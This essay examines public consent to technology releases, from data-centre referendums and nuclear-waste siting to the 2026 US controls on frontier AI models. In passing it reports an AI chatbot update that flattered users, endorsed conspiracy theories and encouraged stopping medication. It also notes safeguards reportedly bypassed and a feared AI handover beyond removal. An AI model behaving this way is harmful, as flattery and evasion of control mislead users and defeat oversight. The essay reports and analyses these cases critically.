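Courts and councils can keep a question off the ballot. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that the law didn't allow a referendum on tax incentives for a data centre, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In Mason, Michigan, residents who thought a data centre ordinance was too weak petitioned against it. The council repealed the ordinance instead of holding a vote, and the mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again at its next meeting.

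Saline Township, also in Michigan, had settled a lawsuit over a data centre with a court-enforced consent agreement. Sheldon (2026), in *Saline Twp Rescinds Industrial Zoning, Ends Data Center Referendum Path*, reports that this agreement, not the zoning, now determined what the developer could build. When the board cancelled the rezoning that residents wanted to vote on, the project continued and the referendum had nothing left to overturn. Settling may have been the township's best option, but residents lost their say over the project.

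Even a perfectly run vote can leave out the people most affected. The City of Industry, near Los Angeles, has about 300 permanent residents and welcomes data centres. The opposition comes mainly from surrounding neighbourhoods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In a first for the country, voters in Monterey Park ban data* (2026). If the residents voted unanimously for a data centre, they would authorise it under local law, but they couldn't consent to the noise and pollution on their neighbours' behalf.

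Councils can also delay a decision with a moratorium, which is a temporary ban. A council vote can reverse those in Denver and Minneapolis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Monterey Park Votes to Permanently Ban Data Centers* (2026). The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes a much longer ban in Kansas. For ten years, it bars data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only a public vote can reverse it. A one-year moratorium is useful if the council spends the year finding out how much water and power the buildings need. A ten-year ban protects residents from a council that changes its mind, but it could also keep out a much cleaner design in year four unless somebody organises another vote.

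### How much power has changed hands

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale of "Democracy Levels" for measuring how much authority a company or government has handed over to a democratic process. The idea comes from the levels of automation in self-driving cars, where control passes from the driver to the machine.

| Level | What the public process does | Example |
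|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the authority decides alone | OpenAI loosens its own release limit in April 2025 |
| 1 | Gives advice | Anthropic asks 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow |
| 2 | Produces a finished decision, which takes effect unless the authority changes or vetoes it by a set procedure | Invented: the public writes rules on how a chatbot may persuade people, and the company can veto a rule only on grounds it has already published |
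| 3 | Makes a binding decision when the authority asks for one | Monterey Park's council puts the data centre ban on the ballot |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a set condition arises | Port Washington must hold a vote on each new district above $10 million |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such decisions take place | Invented: a public assembly can change what triggers a vote on the chatbot's rules |

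The data centre votes fit the scale well, though Ovadya and colleagues designed it with AI companies and regulators in mind. Among AI companies, they found real examples only near the bottom of the scale, except for Meta's Oversight Board, whose binding rulings on individual posts put it at level 4. The board's advice on Meta's general policies is at level 1.

The Oversight Board also shows why a high level isn't enough. It has real power over posts, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public. So Ovadya and colleagues also ask how well the process works, whether the authority can legally bind itself to the result, and whether people trust the process. They warn against raising the level too soon, since a badly informed vote does more damage when it is binding.

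An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions, which is easy to exploit. A company could let the public control its chatbot's tone at level 4, keep every release decision at level 0, and advertise itself as democratic. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for handing over a decision is strongest when outsiders bear some of its costs, can't easily opt out, and have enough at stake to justify the effort. These conditions fit the release of a powerful hacking tool much better than the choice of a chatbot's tone.

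### A host for nuclear waste

In 2010 the Nuclear Waste Management Organization, funded by Canada's nuclear power producers, began a 14-year search for a community willing to host a deep underground store for used reactor fuel. Twenty-two communities responded to its invitation to consider hosting the store, and the organisation narrowed the list to two areas in Ontario.

Three of the four prospective host communities voted in 2024. In the small town of Ignace, about 77% of voters were in favour, compared with roughly 51% in South Bruce, the municipality in the other candidate area. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, the First Nation whose territory includes the site near Ignace, voted in November to continue. The organisation chose that site later the same month, before the fourth community, Saugeen Ojibway Nation, had voted on the South Bruce site in its territory.

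The Nation said its vote didn't approve the project. It had agreed only to detailed studies of whether the site was safe, and the project also needed federal licences. Each yes therefore allowed only the next step, and people could refuse a later one after learning more. In Harwood, by contrast, construction of the data centre began less than a month after residents found out about it.

The Canadian process has weaknesses too. The site is about 40 kilometres from Ignace, and other First Nations and the towns along the transport route had no comparable veto. A small, struggling town may have found it hard to refuse the money and jobs on offer. The waste also has to go somewhere because it already exists, whereas a company can wait to release a new model.

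Few AI companies would wait 14 years, and the model would be obsolete by then. But a regulator could use the same sequence over a few months, with separate permission for testing, a limited release and general sale.

### The best time to say no

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive.

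Changing course on a data centre can quickly become expensive for a city. In Urbana, Ohio, the developer Thor Equities sued after the city changed its rules and adopted a moratorium, blocking a project the company had already proposed. The company offered the city $50 million to settle and let the project go ahead. WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026) reports that the city could be liable for more than $100 million if it keeps fighting the lawsuit, or about $9,000 for each of its roughly 11,000 residents. Voters still approved a ban in November, though nobody yet knew how it would affect the project.

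In Piqua, also in Ohio, commissioners approved a large data centre for Meta in an emergency vote that skipped the usual three readings. A year later, voters banned large data centres, but the city couldn't say whether the ban affected Meta's project. Voters also removed three of the commissioners. Across the state, projects with permits or already under construction will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

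A good reason to protect approved projects is that a builder who has followed the rules and spent $500 million shouldn't lose it all because voters have changed their minds. The fairest solution is to put the terms of withdrawal into the original permission. If a permit lets the town close the site when noise exceeds a stated limit, the company knows the risk before it starts building.

Collingridge's dilemma has exceptions. Governments eventually removed lead from petrol, although nearly every car had depended on it. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers much more easily than a town can remove a building. But it can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and even a hosted model becomes harder to withdraw once hospitals have reorganised their work around it.

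### Sixteen conditions for an experiment on society

One response to the dilemma is to try to predict a technology's effects better. Van de Poel accepts that this helps but expects surprises anyway, so he recommends introducing new technology gradually, as an experiment on society. He adapted the ethical rules for medical research into 16 conditions:

1. Researchers have already used other reasonable ways to learn about the risks and benefits.
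2. Someone monitors the data and the risks while respecting privacy.
3. The people in charge are able and willing to change or stop the experiment.
4. They contain the risks as far as is reasonable.
5. They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more.
6. They keep the arrangements flexible and avoid locking society into the technology.
7. The experiment doesn't weaken society's ability to recover from shocks.
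8. It is reasonable to expect social benefits.
9. It is clear who is responsible for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment.
10. The people exposed to it know about it.
11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve it.
12. The people exposed can influence how it starts, runs and ends.
13. They can withdraw.
14. Vulnerable people stay out of it, receive extra protection or gain particularly from it.
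15. The risks and benefits fall fairly.
16. Any harm is reversible or, failing that, the victims receive compensation.

Simple arithmetic supports small steps. If a chatbot has a fault that seriously harms one user in 5,000, a trial with 1,000 people has only an 18% chance of producing a case. A trial with 10,000 people has an 86% chance and would harm about two of them, while releasing the chatbot to 100 million people at once would harm about 20,000. The trial is useful only if somebody notices the two cases and connects them with the chatbot, which is why the second condition requires monitoring. The trial also does little good if a thief can copy the model while it is running.

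The ability to stop depends partly on technology and partly on motive. OpenAI may be able to switch off a model in minutes but hesitate for weeks because customers have paid for it. A regulator that can order the shutdown would make the third condition much easier to meet. The company could also rehearse a shutdown, for example by switching the model off for an hour and seeing which customers have no backup.

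Van de Poel treats democratic approval as collective consent. He worries that a majority might sacrifice a few people for everyone else's benefit, and several later conditions protect against this. A town that approved a data centre by 60% to 40% would still have to limit the noise for the family next door and compensate them if it failed to do so.

Read strictly, however, the thirteenth condition would bring back the individual veto that led van de Poel to abandon informed consent, because a hospital patient can't withdraw from the risk that criminals will use Astra. He avoids this by treating the conditions as a framework for argument, not a checklist, and by saying that strong moral reasons can override any of them. This is sensible, but somebody has to judge when the reasons are strong enough, and it shouldn't be a company eager to release its product.

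### Withdrawing consent after release

People who discover a problem after a release need a way to tell someone who can act on it. Dai, Raji and colleagues argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026; first published in 2025) that consent to AI, like consent to a government, must continue for as long as the power lasts, so the public should be able to revoke their consent.

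In their system, people report specific experiences they think were harmful. An administrator combines the reports to look for patterns. If a pattern meets a preset condition, the administrator takes a preset action, such as withdrawing the latest version or starting an investigation.

Something like this happened informally in April 2025, after OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained online that it was flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. A few funny or alarming screenshots can spread such a complaint to millions of people, but many serious faults are hard to show in a screenshot. Dai and colleagues contrast the ChatGPT reversal with the response to Reddit stories about people whose long conversations with ChatGPT seemed to have fed severe delusions. Those stories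 led to no similarly decisive action, perhaps partly because they looked like separate personal tragedies.

Reports have wider effects when they are combined. The US reporting system for vaccine side effects helped researchers establish that the increased risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men. The US consumer finance bureau, by contrast, passes each complaint to the bank concerned. Customers get replies, but Dai and colleagues know of no wider enforcement or legislation resulting from the complaints.

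Reports are poor evidence of how common a problem is, because some people never complain and others complain for fun. If a regulator normally receives 20 serious reports a week about a model and must suspend it at 60, random variation will almost never trigger a suspension, but 40 people working for a rival could trigger one by filing false reports. The regulator would need to check a sample of the reports before acting. Someone harmed by a criminal who used Astra might never learn that an AI model was involved, so hospitals and police would have to report too.

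The larger weakness is that a company can read the reports and do nothing, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. An independent group can publish them but can't switch anything off, and it may run out of money. Reporting would become a way to revoke consent only if a law required someone to act on the results. Even then, the reports should lead to a temporary suspension, and a body that also hears from the people the model helps should make the final decision.

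Permission that expires would shift the burden from the public to the model's maker. If a licence to sell a model lasts two years, the maker has to come back and show what happened, and the public doesn't have to campaign to end the licence.

### Consenting to what cannot be undone

Some decisions take away a person's power to withdraw consent. In an extreme case, John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law shouldn't enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. We normally let people make their own choices out of respect for their freedom, but this choice ends that freedom. In Mill's view, the principle of freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free".

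Robert Nozick disagreed and thought a free society would let adults sell themselves into slavery. Mill can't have meant that every permanent choice is invalid, since a patient can consent to losing a leg and couples can decide to have children. He objected to people giving up the power to make later choices. Releasing a model that anyone can download is permanent, but people can still pass laws about its use and repair the software it attacks. Some fear that the handover that divided AI leaders in November 2026 would give a society's government to an AI system that nobody could remove. That would be much closer to the contract Mill rejected.

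A public decision is also harder to defend than the sale of oneself, because it binds other people. Even if Nozick is right that a man may sell himself, it doesn't follow that he may sell his children. A majority that gave up self-government for good would also be giving it up for everyone it outvoted and everyone born later.

Thomas Jefferson thought that the claims of later generations limited even ordinary laws. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, he used mortality tables to calculate that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in a little under 19 years. He concluded that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years, so that the dead would not rule the living. Madison replied that some debts pay for improvements that later people enjoy, and that laws with a fixed end date would make property insecure. His reply is persuasive for debts that fund a bridge or a vaccine,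 but less so when later people have no way to stop paying.

Waiting can be irreversible too. If a new model would lead to a medicine that saves 10,000 lives a year, a six-month delay would mean 5,000 more deaths, which no later vote could reverse. Defenders of delay can rightly answer that the public can end a pause next month but can't end a release that has already spread everywhere. That is a reason to be more careful about the release, but the decision should still take the deaths from delay into account.

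Whether a delay is worthwhile depends largely on what it achieves. Suppose the release also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people, which is 10,000 deaths on average. If six months of safety work would halve that chance, the delay would prevent 5,000 deaths on average, the same number it would cause by holding back the medicine. On these figures, waiting is clearly better if the work would remove nearly all the risk, and clearly worse if the company would do nothing useful in that time. Whoever orders a delay should therefore state its purpose and end date, and the people waiting for the medicine should have a say in extending it.

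## A worked judgement: releasing frontier models in the United States in 2026

In 2026 the US government gained a say over when some frontier models reach the public. It ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two models and asked OpenAI to hold one back, although Congress had passed no law on who may release an AI model. Both companies complied. A defender of this arrangement could claim that the public consented to it through its elected president.

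### From the June order to the December deadlines

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company shared it only with selected partners. The White House responded by drafting an executive order. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release, while companies wanted 14 days, according to TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order*. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who had served as Trump's AI czar, phoned the president to warn that the order would slow innovation. Trump postponed the order, then signed a version with a 30-day limit on 2 June.

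The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order calls this voluntary and says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. Officials had 60 days to work out the details.

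Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

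Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations.

Meanwhile, on 26 June, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news", because the company had planned to release the model to everyone. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

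Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework around the start of August and kept it secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents. The administration declined to produce the key ones despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government listed 30 withheld records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July and records on the framework's legal authority.

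On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. It commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that receives the reports. Trump called it "morally binding", while Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

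The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. The companies then agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by that January date.

### The seven tests

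| Test | Evidence | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision publicly named | The June order is public, but the rules for judging a model are secret | Partly met | Publish the framework, and announce each review and its outcome |
| Deciders authorised | Voters elected the president, but no statute gives anyone the power to approve AI releases | Partly met for the request to OpenAI, doubtful for the order to Anthropic | A statute that says who may delay or stop a release, and on what grounds |
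| Public informed | The government withheld all 60 pages, and its testing centre stopped publishing results | Not met | A plain summary of each review, tested on a sample of readers |
| Persuasion within limits | Critics speak freely, but officials call the scheme voluntary and announce decisions after making them | Partly met | Describe the pressure on companies honestly, and publish the audits, including bad results |
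| Acceptance of this decision measured | National polls asked about the pace of AI and who should test it, not about this arrangement | Not met | A survey that describes the arrangement and its alternatives |
| Informed sample consulted | No randomly chosen group studied the framework or any of the releases | Not met | A deliberative poll before the framework's next revision |
| Permission revocable | Officials can get a model switched off within hours, but the people at risk can't make them do it | Partly met | An expiry date, and a right to ask an independent body for a review |

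Several of these verdicts need explaining.

The order sets out a procedure for covered frontier models but doesn't define the term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered and who had access to it. About 100 organisations had early access to models by August, but the government hadn't published how it chose them, according to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. A software firm left off the list therefore can't find out whether it was excluded for failing a security check or for not knowing whom to contact.

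The government's two interventions in June rested on different authority. The second, a request to OpenAI, needed no statute. But it came two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would harm its business. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result licensing in all but name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion on the day of the limited release. Nobody outside the talks knows whether OpenAI would have agreed if the government had not acted against Anthropic first.

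The order to Anthropic was compulsory, so it needed a legal basis. Congress has given the Commerce Department power over exports, but according to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, the export rules don't easily fit a model that people use over the internet. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration cancelled it in May 2025.

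The government became less open with the public about AI models as the models became more dangerous. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the federal centre that tests AI models has stopped publishing its findings and has no permanent leader, and that officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Some people think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more money and attention. They could also make a bad test result easier to hide, and the public would have no way of knowing.

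The administration's public case for its policy gets a mixed result. People know who is speaking, and critics are easy to find. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) fairly presents the order's aims as protecting critical infrastructure and keeping America ahead. "Voluntary" was also a fair description on 2 June. After 12 June it left out what had happened to Anthropic, so anyone who knew only the official description would badly underestimate the government's power.

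The accord's text, quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, says its four layers will give the public confidence that the technology is working as intended. That confidence should depend on what the auditors find, but the companies choose their own auditors, and the accord sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them.

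On 4 October, Trump announced a task force that will lead engagement with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. It has until about 1 February, 120 days, to review AI's risks and the existing laws. Such meetings can produce good ideas, but the government chooses who attends. Before the task force existed, its chairman, Jay Clayton, had ruled out a pause on more advanced models, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports. A consultation could still influence how companies release models, but probably not whether they keep building stronger ones.

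The evidence is most encouraging on the last test, because officials got a widely used model offline in an evening. But only officials can do this. Like most executive orders, the June order says it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a hospital worried about a model can't use it to demand a review, and a bank that depended on Fable 5 couldn't use it to appeal. Clayton argues that consumer-protection and product-liability laws already deal with harm from AI, but those laws mostly help people after they have been hurt.

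### What can be said for the arrangement

Defenders of the government's role can point out that voters elected Trump. Before 2026, OpenAI's executives would have decided alone when to release GPT-5.6. Now an elected president had a part in the decision, and voters' representatives could question him about it. The government may also have tried persuasion before it turned to export controls. A senior White House official told Politico that officials had first spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

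Given this argument, the GPT-5.6 request now passes on authorisation, provided that OpenAI was really free to refuse. The argument gives less support to the order to Anthropic, because winning an election gives a president only the powers of the office. It is also hard to find a mandate for release controls in the 2024 campaign, when Trump promised to repeal Joe Biden's AI order, saying it hindered innovation.

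Defenders can also say that security requires secrecy, and they are right about the test itself. A company that knew the questions could train its model to avoid the threshold, and criminals would learn which attacks the government worries about most. But the government has long kept methods secret while publishing rules. De Mooy's example is encryption software, where the export rules stated which key lengths triggered controls and officials kept their assessment methods classified.

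Officials could similarly publish what kinds of hacking ability trigger a review, how many models they have reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. If a list of the organisations with early access would help attackers choose targets, officials could explain how organisations qualify without naming them. The need for secrecy therefore excuses some of the missing information but doesn't change the verdict. The verdict might change if congressional committees had seen the full record and could vouch for it. Instead, several senators had to write to the administration for basic information about the framework.

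The remaining defence is that there was too little time. GPT-5.6 spent 12 days in limited release and Fable 5 spent 19 days offline, and Congress can hardly pass a bill in that time. Nobody could have assembled a random sample of citizens in the 90 minutes Anthropic reportedly had. This is a good excuse for acting in June without passing a new statute or consulting an informed sample.

By December, lack of time was a much weaker excuse. Six months had passed since the order, and the Norwegian deliberative poll on government AI needed only one day of discussion. Congress had also had time to work on a statute, and members had introduced bills such as the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

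### What can be said against it

The critics object to how officials acted, but hardly any of them object to the government checking dangerous models. De Mooy calls review before release reasonable in principle, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

One complaint is that nobody gave the executive this power. Just Security argues that a compulsory permit system would need either an existing statute, which the June order doesn't cite, or a new one. If the voluntary scheme is really a permit system, both OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases fail on authorisation. The verdict therefore depends largely on what would have happened to a company that refused a review. The government could settle this by stating publicly that refusal carries no penalty, and by naming the legal power it would use to block a release it thought too dangerous.

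Keeping the criteria secret does more damage, because outsiders can't tell whether the government is acting on safety concerns or hostility to the company. In March, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually gives foreign adversaries, and they were still in court over it. Anthropic said that other models already on the market could do what Fable 5 had done, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The Commerce Department may have had better evidence that it couldn't reveal. If the department had published a threshold beforehand, outsiders could at least have asked whether Fable 5 crossed it and its competitors didn't.

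To show how far this discretion goes, the Center for American Progress imagines that an administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but under the present rules it might stay hidden if they had. This complaint lowers the first verdict to a fail, because the public can't know what has been decided if it can't see the rules. It also weakens the verdict on revocability, because people can't effectively challenge a decision without knowing the grounds for it.

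The third complaint is that the bargaining was private. The companies asked for the review window to be cut from 90 days to 14 and got it cut to 30, winning 60 of the 76 days in dispute. The shorter window may be better policy. Lobbyists also influence statutes, but a bill would at least have been public. People living near a hospital that criminals might attack had no way to argue for 90 days, or to know that 90 was being considered. Anthropic's terms for getting Fable 5 back were also private, so the next company will have to guess what it must promise.

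This last complaint also counts against authorisation, since the companies had far more influence than the people at risk. On the published evidence, the critics are right about the order to Anthropic, and the defenders are right that an elected government should have a say in releases like these. The administration can fairly claim that it acted under an elected president, but not that the public agreed to the rules, because it has refused to publish them.

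### How other arrangements score

In April, before the June order, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rated six existing or proposed ways of governing AI as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six requirements. Rost had earlier applied the same requirements to a superhuman system.

| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Correction and shutdown | Freedom from domination | Authority at the right level | Resilience |
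|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software such as COMPAS | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| US regulation of medical AI | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| International nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
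| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

The companies' commitments did worst partly because no outside body could make a company withdraw a model. The order to Anthropic changed that. By Rost's definitions, correction and shutdown would now probably rise to adequate, since an outside authority has used its power. Legitimacy might rise from failing to strained, the grade for arrangements with a contested democratic basis or secret criteria. Freedom from domination would stay at failing for the public, which still has no effective way to contest a release.

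Rost designed the scale and assigned the grades alone, and some of the grades are debatable. The British institute fails on correction because it can't block a release, while the companies get the milder grade of "strained" because they can correct themselves. Rost admits that a reviewer could reasonably fail the companies too. The six cases also can't show whether the companies' commitments did badly because the models are so capable or because the commitments are so weak.

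The Food and Drug Administration's high marks suggest that weak rules explain a good deal. The agency has authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, and it can order recalls. It also lets manufacturers get advance approval for a defined range of changes, so only changes outside that range need a new review. A developer that updates a frontier model every few weeks could have the same kind of permit. It could freely improve the model's translations, for example, but would need a new review if the model's success rate at breaking into practice networks rose above an agreed figure.

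The European Union regulates AI by statute. Its AI Act, which the European Parliament passed after extensive public consultation, came into force in 2024. The Act's binding rules include a published threshold for the most powerful models, based on training computation, so developers can tell in advance whether they are likely to be covered. De Mooy warns that this measure is crude, because later training can make a model more dangerous without much extra computation. Still, the Act would pass the tests on naming the decision and authorising the deciders, which the American arrangement only partly meets. Rost nevertheless rates its legitimacy as strained, partly because unelected standards bodies turn words such as "fairness" into technical requirements. Enforcement is also behind schedule. By early 2025, only three of the 27 member countries had named both required authorities, and some deadlines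 have slipped to late 2027. A country without a working authority may have clear legal power to withdraw a dangerous system but nobody ready to use it. By contrast, the Commerce Department got Fable 5 offline the same evening, despite its doubtful legal power.
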